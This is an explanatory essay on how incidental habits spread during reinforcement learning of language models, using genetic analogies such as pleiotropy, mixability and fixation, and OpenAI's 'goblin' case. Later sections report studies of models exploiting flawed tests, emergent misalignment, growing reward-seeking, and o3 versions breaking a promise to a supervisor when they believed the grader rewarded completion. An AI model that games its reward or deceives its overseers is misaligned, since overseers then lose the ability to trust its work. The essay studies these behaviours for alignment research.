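In the geometry example, numbering the steps (H) followed setting up coordinates (C) because C was already in the text when the model chose whether to use H. A habit can also spread without appearing in any rewarded rollout. If it depends on the same parameters as a rewarded behaviour, an update that strengthens that behaviour also changes the habit, even on prompts outside the batch. This resembles pleiotropy in genetics, where one gene affects several traits and recombination can't separate its effects.

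### Why two traits change together

In *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, Chebib and Guillaume (2021) compare linkage and pleiotropy as causes of genetic correlation between traits. A gene may be pleiotropic because, for example, its enzyme has several targets. They mention variants associated with a higher risk of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, but a lower risk of rheumatoid arthritis. Repairing such a variant to prevent one disease could make the other more likely.

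Linkage and pleiotropy can be hard to tell apart at first. *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* gives the correlation between two traits in a backcross, where breeders cross a hybrid with one of its parent lines. If a separate gene controls each trait, the correlation is 1 − 2r or its negative, where r is the probability of recombination between the genes. If one gene controls both traits, it is 1 or −1. With r = 0.01, linkage gives 0.98, almost the same as pleiotropy. Over further generations of random mating, recombination would reduce the correlation due to linkage, as it did in the plant example, but the correlation due to pleiotropy would still be 1.

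do O and Whitlock (2023), in *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, used this difference to measure pleiotropy in simulated populations. They shuffled the gene variants at random among individuals and recalculated the covariance between traits. Shuffling destroys linkage disequilibrium but leaves the effects of each gene unchanged, so any covariance that remains comes from pleiotropy.

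Even complete linkage differs from pleiotropy. Chebib and Guillaume simulated 5,000 individuals over 50,000 generations, with selection favouring matching values of two traits. Pairs of genes that never recombined maintained a lower correlation between the traits than pleiotropic genes did, especially when mutations were rare. One mutation in a pleiotropic gene can change both traits, but a linked pair needs a mutation in each gene.

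### The response to selection

Breeders and evolutionary biologists predict such side effects with an equation that *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* writes as

Δz̄ = Gβ.

This has the same form as the calculation for C and H. The genetic covariance matrix G has the variances of the traits on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The selection gradient β is the list of regression coefficients, which were 0.6 for C and 0 for H. Their product Δz̄ is the list of changes in the average traits over one generation. For two traits, the equation gives

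- Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
- Δz̄₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* calls the diagonal terms the direct response and the off-diagonal terms the indirect response, and by that definition all of H's rise was an indirect response.

Suppose a breeder selects for taller plants and ignores leaf width. The selection gradient is 0.5 per centimetre for height and zero for leaf width, the genetic variance of height is 4, and the covariance between height and leaf width is 1.2. In one generation, height then increases by 4 × 0.5 = 2 centimetres, and leaf width by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 millimetres.

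How much the leaves gain depends on the source of the covariance. If it comes from linkage disequilibrium between genes on different chromosomes, free recombination halves it every generation. The leaves gain 0.6 millimetres, then 0.3, then 0.15, and their total gain never exceeds 1.2. If the covariance comes from pleiotropy and G stays the same, they gain 0.6 millimetres every generation, or 6 millimetres after ten. Growing more plants would make this gain more predictable but wouldn't change its expected size.

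### Overlapping gradients

In a neural network, the indirect response comes from overlap between gradients. Suppose a rollout with advantage A contains token a after the text x. Training on that token can also change the probability of a different token b after an unrelated text x′, if the gradients of the two tokens' log-probabilities overlap.

1. The update for token a moves the parameters by ηA ∇ log π(a|x), where η is the learning rate.
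2. For a small move, the change in any quantity is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the move. An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.
3. The log-probability of b after x′ therefore changes by about

Δ log π(b|x′) ≈ ηA ⟨∇ log π(b|x′), ∇ log π(a|x)⟩.

The inner product is positive if changing the parameters to make a more likely also makes b more likely, negative if it makes b less likely, and zero if the two tokens depend on separate parameters. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the version for whole rollouts, which adds up these terms over every token and averages over rollouts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a similar formula, derived for supervised training, to analyze over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

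The inner products correspond to G, and the advantages correspond to β. Like G, the matrix of inner products is symmetric, so in a single small step a influences b as much as b would influence a. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry of this kind for one-step updates. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the similarity between two inputs in gradient space stays relatively stable during training, so an overlap between gradients mostly persists from one batch to the next, unlike a chance pairing between a word and a reward.

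The covariances in G describe individuals in a population, and the covariance rule for H likewise described sampled rollouts. An inner product between gradients differs because it doesn't require any rollout to contain b, so a habit can have zero covariance with reward on every prompt and still spread.

### Why the overlap survives averaging

Let g be the policy gradient averaged over the whole batch. The log-probability of b then changes by about η ⟨∇ log π(b|x′), g⟩. As the batch grows, g approaches the gradient of the expected reward, which isn't zero while the model still has something to learn. Averaging therefore removes the part of this change that comes from noise in g, but keeps the part that comes from overlap between ∇ log π(b|x′) and the gradient of the expected reward.

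Suppose a model has three parameters, s, p and q. The log-odds that an answer contains a certain word are s + p under one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) and s + q under another, so the two prompts share only s. Including the word raises the reward under the first prompt and has no effect on it under the second.

| Parameter | Average push from rollouts under the first prompt | Average push from rollouts under the second prompt |
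|---|---|---|
| s (shared) | c | 0 |
| p (first prompt only) | c | 0 |
| q (second prompt only) | 0 | 0 |

Here c is the association between the word and the reward. After a small step, the log-odds of the word rise by 2ηc under the first prompt and by ηc under the second. Rollouts under the second prompt don't counteract this rise, because the word is neutral there and their pushes on s cancel.

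As with any useful habit, a larger batch makes c easier to distinguish from the noise on s, so the word is more certain to spread to the second prompt.

Averaging does cancel overlaps that vary in sign. If the rewarded behaviour pushes b up in some rollouts and down equally strongly in others, the average push approaches zero as rollouts accumulate. An overlap remains if it has the same sign across most of the rewarded rollouts.

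Tomihari's results suggest that this is common for individual words. The last layer of a language model stores a list of weights for each token, and the token's score is the inner product of these weights with a feature vector that summarises the text so far. Reinforcing a token moves its weights towards the feature vector of the text before it. This also raises the token's score after other texts whose feature vectors point in similar directions. Tomihari measured the average cosine similarity between feature vectors from different samples, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. It was 0.606 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and 0.656 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

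Suppose two texts have feature vectors of equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.606, and the same word is rare after both. If this last-layer effect raises the word's probability fourfold after the rewarded text, it would raise it by a factor of about 2.3 after the other. Training also changes the layers that produce the feature vectors, which may limit the spread to other texts. The similarities also vary a lot, and the lowest in the Qwen model was 0.042. Tomihari's experiments confirmed that reinforcement learning makes the model's predictions more concentrated, but they did not measure the spread of a particular word.

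### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-known case of a spreading word. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words in its check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

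Creature metaphors became much more common with GPT-5.4 and were concentrated among users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who would undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

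OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The company also tracked the words during training. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs later became training data, and a search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

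OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

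### Selection under one prompt, spread to the others

OpenAI says that it unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The rise in goblins under the Nerdy prompt was therefore selection, as when salt tolerance spreads in salty soil, although it is sometimes treated as an example of a useless habit that accompanied success. Averaging over more rollouts would have strengthened the habit, because the word really was associated with higher reward.

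The audit alone doesn't fully settle this, because it compared whole outputs. If playful answers scored higher and also tended to mention goblins, the word would have been associated with higher reward even if it had no effect on the score. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answer and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself raised the score. The audit does rule out prompt difficulty as an explanation, because it compared outputs for the same task.

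The rise without the Nerdy prompt looks like a shared-parameter effect, since the Nerdy reward did not apply there and so did not select for the habit directly. For a rare word, multiplying its frequency is nearly the same as adding a fixed amount to its log-odds, so in the three-parameter model a nearly equal relative rise under both prompts would mean that most of the learning went into s and little into p. It would also explain how the habit could spread so fully while two thirds of the mentions still came from Nerdy. For example, if mentions per hundred responses rose from 1 to 3 under Nerdy and were 78 times rarer elsewhere, they would have risen from about 0.013 to 0.04 elsewhere.

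OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. OpenAI does not describe a run without the Nerdy reward, which would show whether something else in training made the words more common under both conditions. The increase in GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence for shared parameters, because that model's supervised data mentioned goblins.

### A controlled goblin experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, based one experiment on the goblins. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to mention goblins in answers to varied questions. They trained each copy under a single system prompt and tested it under many others. Using 15 training prompts in all and adding three more behaviours (flattering the user, exploiting flawed tests in coding tasks, and reasoning briefly), they made 120 fine-tuned models.

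When the model learned the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit appeared under most other prompts, but when it learned the habit under some other prompts, the habit stayed with the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona, which is how it behaves without special instructions. Before training, they averaged the model's internal activations under each prompt and measured the distance from the average under the default prompt. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts stayed more local, and the average correlation between distance and locality was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

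They also found where the habit was stored by replacing a fine-tuned model's activations at certain tokens with those of the original model. When the goblins had spread widely, they removed much of the habit by replacing the activations at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the same under every prompt. When the goblins had stayed local, replacing the activations at the system prompt had the same effect. This resembles the division between s and p, although it concerns activations rather than parameters.

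Changing the distance also changed the spread. Zhao and colleagues first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would with no prompt. They then trained it to mention goblins. The preparation modestly reduced the gap between the goblin rate under the training prompt and the average elsewhere, from 61.9 percentage points to 51.3. For flattery, the gap fell much more, from 26.0 points to 5.6.

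Most of this training was supervised, so it involved no reward or advantage. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, the models learned to exploit flawed tests in 42–55% of cases. A penalty for departing from a reference persona reduced this to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the models kept their gains in accuracy. The penalty changes the direction of the update, which averaging over more rollouts would not do.

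### Measuring the overlap directly

The inner product between gradients can be measured, and some studies of emergent misalignment have come close to doing so. In emergent misalignment, models fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, tend to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. These studies use supervised fine-tuning, where the inner product has the same role but each training example replaces a rewarded rollout.

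Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from models fine-tuned on the insecure code, and computed a compressed gradient for every example and answer. In a Mistral model, the gradient of a random insecure example overlapped more with those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a random secure example did 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Both models were already misaligned when they were measured, so these figures don't show that the overlap existed beforehand and caused the misalignment to spread beyond code.

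Another of their experiments is closer to a causal test. They ranked the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how much their gradients overlapped with those of unsafe answers, and removed the top 20%. Most of these examples looked harmless. An automated attack on the safety training of a small Qwen model succeeded 37% of the time after the model was trained on the remaining examples, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the examples, the rate was 47.3%. Gradient overlap therefore predicted a side effect that was not apparent from the text of the examples.

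The overlap may not lie in any one obvious direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations associated with misaligned behaviour. Stopping the weights from updating along these directions barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% instead of 26.7%. Presumably the model learned the same behaviour through other weight changes. Removing the directions from the activations throughout training eliminated misaligned answers, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task, so we can conclude little from this about whether the misalignment can be separated from the task.

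*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found moderate to high overlap between the activation changes that narrow fine-tuning caused on the training prompts and those it caused on unrelated prompts. None of these studies measured the gradient overlap between a rewarded habit and an unrewarded one before reinforcement learning and then checked whether that overlap predicted the spread. The goblins would be a good subject for this test.

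### From a game to other social choices

A shared-parameter effect can also involve behaviour that is harder to count than a word. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a language model on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The model's reward was its own payoff against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect.

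Jiao and colleagues then gave it three tests outside the game:

- the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say
- Social Value Orientation, a set of choices about how much oneself and someone else should receive
- the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, which asks about attitudes to oneself and others.

The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic after training. The reward covered only the game, so neither selection on these answers nor hitchhiking within the rollouts can explain the shift. Jiao and colleagues suggest that narrow training can change latent social preferences.

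A simpler explanation for much of the result may be that the model applied one rewarded rule to similar-looking problems. The rule "choose the option that gives me more" wins the game against a cooperative opponent, and it also produces selfish choices in the Dictator Game and in Social Value Orientation. The questionnaire results are harder to explain this way, but what a model writes about its attitudes may not match how it acts. The reported comparison is also with the model before training, so it doesn't separate the effect of learning to defect from other effects of reinforcement learning. Comparing it with a copy trained on the same game with a reward for cooperation would help separate them.

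Other experiments have had mixed results on how far such effects spread. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned to exploit flaws in their reward and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments. They did not become broadly misaligned, and the behaviour seemed to generalise very little beyond situations where reward was easy to get. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits learned in four environments with deliberate loopholes were "not always narrow". OpenAI has found that desirable behaviour can spread too. Reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks outside the training domains.

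Trying to remove all overlap between gradients would be a mistake. *Behavior Injection* identifies strong "data co-influence", meaning that training on some samples affects performance on others, as one of two conditions for reinforcement learning to work well. Without it, learning to solve one algebra problem would not help a model with the next.

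## Does more varied training remove incidental habits or favour general ones?

Averaging can show that a habit is incidental only if the rollouts differ in the right ways. Training on more kinds of task adds variety, and a habit that accompanies success on one kind may not accompany it on the others. Biologists have studied a similar question about sexual reproduction, which combines each gene variant with many different variants of other genes.

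### Good mixers

Sex breaks up successful combinations of genes, because even an exceptionally fit plant passes only half of its genes to each seed. Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and their colleagues think this helps to explain the role of sex in evolution. Their mixability theory holds that the variants that spread in a sexual population are those that do reasonably well in many combinations, even if they belong to no outstanding one.

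The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) illustrates the theory with two genes, each with three variants. It assigns each combination a fitness, meaning the number of offspring it leaves.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| B3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

In an asexual population, offspring copy the whole combination. If all nine combinations start equally common, A1B1 and A2B2 together make up 90% of the population after ten generations.

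Now suppose mating shuffles the two genes completely in every generation. Let x be the share of A3 among the A variants and of B3 among the B variants, with the other variants of each gene equally common.

- An organism with A3 has B3 with probability x and fitness 6, and otherwise has fitness 4. Its average is 4 + 2x.
- An organism with A1 has B1 and B2 equally often, which average 4, and it also has fitness 4 with B3. Its average is 4, whatever x is.

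A3 and B3 therefore spread, each rising from a third to 85% in ten generations. The population ends with a fitness of 6, although 7 was possible.

To define mixability, Livnat and colleagues split the fitness of each combination into separate contributions and a remainder:

F(A_iB_j) = a_i + b_j + ε_ij.

They choose the terms that minimise the sum of the squared remainders ε, and the mixability of the combination is a_i + b_j. For the table above, this gives A3B3 a mixability of 5.1 and A1B1 a mixability of 3.8. (The article uses rougher figures with the same ranking.) Most of A1B1's advantage comes from its remainder, which sex does not pass on.

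Variants that do well with many partners do not always prevail. If A1 and B1 each already account for 60% of their gene's variants, and the others for 20% each, an organism with A1 has an average fitness of 5.2 and one with A3 only 4.4. A1 and B1 then spread even with complete shuffling, because they occur together so often. In any one generation, a variant's success depends on how well it does with the partners that are common at the time.

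Vasylenko, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Sex*, compare this shuffling to the random assignment of people to groups in an experiment. A variant's success with a random sample of partners predicts its success with partners outside that sample. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, simulated 2,000 individuals with 16 genes and two variants of each, which allows 65,536 combinations. About 4% of these occurred. When one variant was on average 1.1% better than its rival across all possible combinations, it spread more than its rival in 58% of trials. When the difference was 8% or more, it did so in 98% to 100% of trials without random drift.

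Developers hope for something similar from varied training, but the theory has limits. Vasylenko and colleagues point out that if the fitness of a combination were a random function of its variants, testing a variant with some partners would not help predict how it does with others. The simulations also cover only new combinations of existing variants, not new mutations. Sean Rice, an evolutionary biologist interviewed by the Simons Foundation, noted that sex may help simply by producing new combinations faster than mutation does, which would be hard to separate from the effect of mixability.

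### Single variants or whole combinations

Mixability also has a link to an algorithm from machine learning. Livnat and Papadimitriou's *Sex as an Algorithm* describes work with Erick Chastain and Umesh Vazirani on weak selection, where differences in fitness are small. The frequency x_i of a gene's i-th variant then changes in one generation to

x_i′ = x_i (1 + s m_i) / Z.

Here s sets the strength of selection, m_i is the variant's average advantage in the current gene pool, and Z makes the frequencies sum to one. This is the multiplicative weights update, a method for choosing repeatedly among options by multiplying each option's weight by a factor that grows with its payoff. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, extended the result by dropping the assumptions that selection is weak and genes are statistically independent.

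The formula has the same form as the idealised update behind the covariance rule, which multiplies the probabilities of rollouts. This similarity does not show that reinforcement learning works like sex. A commentary on the original paper pointed out that asexual populations follow the same rule, with whole genotypes as the options. Livnat and Papadimitriou accept this and reply that under sex each gene applies the rule separately to its own variants. The comparison therefore depends on the unit whose weight the update multiplies, and multiplying the probabilities of whole rollouts corresponds to the asexual case. A real policy lies somewhere between the asexual and sexual cases, because it builds rollouts from smaller choices and uses the same parameters for similar choices elsewhere.

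Whether selection acts on single variants or on whole genotypes depends on how fast recombination breaks combinations up. Suppose two variants are useful only together, and the pair is rare but leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that other combinations leave. Recombination separates the pair with probability r per generation, and because the pair is rare, the separated variants almost never join another copy of the right partner. The number of intact pairs is therefore multiplied by about (1 + s)(1 − r) each generation. With s = 0.1, this factor is 1.089 if r = 0.01, so the pair spreads as a unit, and 0.55 if r = 0.5, so the pair disappears. The pair spreads only if r is below about 9%.

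Richard Neher and Boris Shraiman showed in 2009 that when many genes interact, selection can shift abruptly from whole genotypes to single variants as recombination increases. In their simulations, the shift happened at a critical recombination rate that depended on the strength of the interactions. Below that rate, variants stayed together in whole genotypes that competed like clones.

For a language model, the nearest counterpart to the recombination rate r is how often the policy uses one part of a familiar solution without the rest. Training on more kinds of task raises this frequency if the tasks call for different combinations of the same parts. Adding many new problems that all suit the same template does not change it.

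### The coin at the end of the level

Varying the right feature of training can weaken an incidental habit, as in a well-known case from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agents learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end. When they also moved the coin in some training levels, agents ignored it less often as the share of those levels grew.

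We can roughly estimate how much variety this takes. Suppose half of a policy's rollouts head for the coin and always reach it, while the other half run right and miss the coin in half of the levels where it has moved.

| Share of levels with a moved coin | Success rate of running right | Rollouts needed for a signal three times the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |
| 2% | 99% | About 1,800 |
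| 20% | 90% | About 160 |

In the last two cases, the update needs about 35 rollouts in levels with a moved coin. The other levels reward both strategies equally, so they give no evidence about which is better. Averaging can therefore work when the coin moves in one level out of fifty, but even a million rollouts will not help if it never moves. The real agents needed more than this, because early in training they also failed for other reasons, and because a policy that nearly always runs right produces few rollouts of the other strategy for comparison.

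CoinRun agents were small networks that learned from images. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies language models and shows that variety is powerful but has a limit. In its problems, the usual tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working, and the model should switch to another, such as a hammer. When the untrained model rarely tried the hammer, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the already small probability of trying the hammer by a quarter to a half.

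When switching succeeded often enough across the problems, the models learned to switch whenever the default failed. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the untrained model and the best possible policy. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points because what it had learned from the other rules carried over. The skill that spread in this case was useful, but a pattern could spread this way without being useful.

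### Diluting a habit and opposing it

Applying the covariance rule to a mixture of tasks makes the comparison with mixability more exact. Suppose habit X has a covariance of 0.10 on one kind of task and zero on all others, while habit Y has a covariance of 0.02 on every kind.

| Kinds of task, in equal shares | Average covariance of X | Average covariance of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
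| 100 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

X spreads five times as fast as Y when training uses one kind of task, but Y spreads twenty times as fast as X when it uses a hundred. Y's link to success is weak, but it holds in every kind of task.

However, X loses only when all tasks are counted together. On its own kind of task, its covariance is still 0.10, and it keeps spreading there, though more slowly because fewer rollouts in each batch come from that kind. X is neutral on the new tasks, so they do not select against it. Likewise, in the earlier example of two system prompts, rollouts under the prompt with no reward for the word did nothing to stop its spread.

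More varied training reduces X only if X lowers success on some tasks, as running right does when the coin is moved. If X had a covariance of 0.10 on one kind of task and −0.02 on each of nine others, the average would be −0.008. To the extent that the same parameters produce X on all ten, the update would discourage it even on the task where it accompanies success. A policy that can tell the tasks apart might still learn to keep X on that one task and drop it elsewhere. Developers who want to remove a habit therefore gain more from tasks on which it does harm than from a larger number of tasks on which it has no effect.

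### Patterns that pay in every environment

Some people who study AI risk worry about habits like Y. They often start from the behavioural selection model, which predicts a trained model's motives from which patterns of thinking lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, summarises the idea as a pattern growing during reinforcement learning if it correlates with high reward. This is the covariance rule applied to reasoning, although the behavioural selection model can also include other kinds of selection, such as developers discarding versions that behave badly in tests.

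Different motives can produce the same well-rewarded behaviour. A model might want reward for its own sake, want it as a means to some other aim, or have a set of narrow drives that happen to suit its training environments. In a new environment, the narrow drives may not fit, but a general motive such as wanting reward already applies, so training strengthens the general motive again. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow drive for each kind may be enough, and training favours general motives much less.

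*Physics of RL* turns the argument into equations. The post calls a model reward-seeking if it habitually reasons about wanting to achieve reward and then acts accordingly. In each environment,

expected reward = pu + (1 − p)v,

where p is the probability that a rollout is reward-seeking, u is the average reward of those rollouts (the reward-seeking skill), and v is the average reward of the others (the local skill). All three lie between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent on this formula changes their log-odds at the following rates.

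- For p, the rate is p(1 − p)(u − v).
- For u, it is α_u p u(1 − u).
- For v, it is α_v (1 − p) v(1 − v).

The first expression is the association between reward-seeking and reward. The other two mean that the model improves at whichever approach it uses more. The constants α_u and α_v, called "learnabilities", allow one skill to be easier to learn than the other.

The post adds transfer between environments, so that an increase in reward-seeking or in either skill in one environment also produces a smaller increase in the others. It also assumes that every rollout is either reward-seeking or not, that effects from different environments simply add up, and that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not improve the reward-seeking approach.

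Suppose reasoning about the grader helps at first, so u is greater than v, but the model rarely does it. Reward-seeking grows until the local skill improves enough to close the gap, so how far it grows depends on how fast each changes. If there are N environments and a fraction c of the change in reward-seeking in each transfers to every other, the log-odds of p move k = 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast. If local skills do not transfer, they improve no faster than before.

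When p is small, its rate of change is about kp²(u − v), so 1/p falls at a rate of about k(u − v). Suppose, for example, that u stays at 80%, v starts at 20%, and α_v is 1. Then 1/p falls by about 3.9k by the time v catches up. If reward-seeking starts in 1% of rollouts, 1/p starts at 100, so reward-seeking needs a k of about 26 to take over, which means about 50 environments when c = 0.5. If it starts in 0.1% of rollouts, it needs about 500 environments.

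The post likewise reports that a lower starting probability raises the number of environments needed, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Simulations with up to 10,000 non-identical environments gave a similar pattern, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred no worse than local skills. If local skills transfer better, the equations can instead show more environments favouring the local skills.

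No experiment has tested these equations yet. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, warns against taking the details too seriously, and thinks it is probably not worth developing the mathematics further until someone confirms some of its features. To test the equations, the author proposes fine-tuning language models so that reasoning about reward gives them a known advantage, training them on one environment or on many, and comparing the outcomes with the equations.

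A commenter objected that arithmetic also generalises across environments but is not reward-seeking. The author agreed that the same is true of most abstract reasoning skills that developers want. The equations are not specific to reasoning about graders, so they give the same reason to expect varied training to strengthen careful checking. They also describe expected updates, without sampling noise, so the model already assumes perfect averaging, and this does not stop reward-seeking from taking over.

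### Reward-seeking during a real training run

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured something close to this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that does what its developers want behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

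1. They wrote synthetic documents, in the style of pretraining text, in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second set of documents reversed the two preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader on coding style also grew during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

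These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general pattern of this kind. They are weaker evidence about the effect of variety, because the experiment compared earlier and later points in one run, not runs with few and many environments. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues expect the pattern to grow with further training because tracking the grader scores well in many environments, which is the argument of the behavioural selection model.

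They also doubt that a wider range of training tasks would remove reward-seeking. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues could separate the coin from the end of the level. Reward-seeking is harder to separate from reward, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards earns a high score on any task, however unusual. Training on a task discourages reward-seeking only if the model misjudges what the grader rewards.

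If two patterns earn the same reward on every task, something other than reward has to decide between them. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a simple policy chooses among two equally good strategies and a worse one. Under the average update, whichever good strategy starts out more likely keeps pulling further ahead of the other as long as the policy still sometimes chooses the worse one. The post considers only one task and leaves the effect of variety open. But if both strategies also earn the same on every new task, reward on those tasks won't favour the one that started behind.

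The same difficulty arises when a harmless habit follows from a useful choice, as numbering the steps followed from setting up coordinates. Suppose the useful choice is now to check the work carefully, which helps on every kind of task, and the model usually announces afterwards that it has checked. With the same frequencies as in the geometry example, the covariance between the announcement and reward is 0.12 on each kind of task, so the average is 0.12 however many kinds there are. Training therefore makes the announcement more common along with the checking.

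## What happens when a habit appears in nearly every rollout?

If training keeps rewarding careful checking, the announcement that follows the checking can spread until almost every rollout contains it. The announcement's covariance with reward then shrinks almost to zero, whether the announcement helps, hurts or has no effect.

Let p be the share of rollouts that contain a habit, R₁ their average reward, and R₀ the average reward of the other rollouts. The average over all rollouts is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, so the covariance of the habit with reward is

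pR₁ − p[pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀] = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

The difference R₁ − R₀ compares rollouts with and without the habit, and p(1 − p) is the habit's variance. Suppose rollouts succeed 50% of the time with the habit and 70% without it. The covariance is −0.05 if half of the rollouts contain the habit, −0.018 at 90%, −0.002 at 99% and −0.0002 at 99.9%. At 100%, R₀ is undefined because no rollout lacks the habit, and the covariance is zero.

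The same is true of a gene variant at fixation. If every chromosome in a plant population carries the petal-stripe variant B, then P(B) = 1 and P(AB) = P(A), so D is zero for any other variant A. Even if the stripe reduces seed production, selection cannot remove it, because every plant has it. Offspring keep inheriting B until a mutation or a migrant brings in an alternative, just as each updated policy inherits a universal habit from the previous one.

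### The group average cancels what every rollout shares

Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group begin with the word "Let's", and 3 of them succeed. Each success has an advantage of 13/16 and each failure −3/16. The 16 rollouts chose the same token after the same prompt, so all of them contribute the same gradient, v = ∇ log π("Let's" | prompt). The group's push on that choice is

v × (3 × 13/16 − 13 × 3/16) / 16 = 0.

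If every rollout in a group shares a habit, the pushes on that habit cancel exactly within the group, whatever the rewards, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation doesn't change this. By contrast, the choice between "So" and "Thus" had an average push of zero, but a single group could still push it either way.

With a fixed baseline of 0.5 instead of one computed from the group, the advantages in this group would sum to 3 × 0.5 − 13 × 0.5 = −5, and the update would discourage "Let's" merely because the problem was hard. Easier problems would have to offset that push.

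In practice the cancellation is often slightly incomplete. The version of GRPO in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 500 tokens and two wrong ones of 1,000. The shared opening then gets a combined weight of 1/500 − 1/1,000 = 1/1,000, as much as one correct answer contributes alone. Training reinforces the opening because the correct answers happened to be shorter.

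That leftover push has little effect on a token that is already nearly certain. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows that if a sampled token had probability 1 − ε, one update changes that probability by an amount proportional to ε². With two options, reinforcing a token at 99.9% therefore changes its probability about 125,000 times less than reinforcing a token at 50%.

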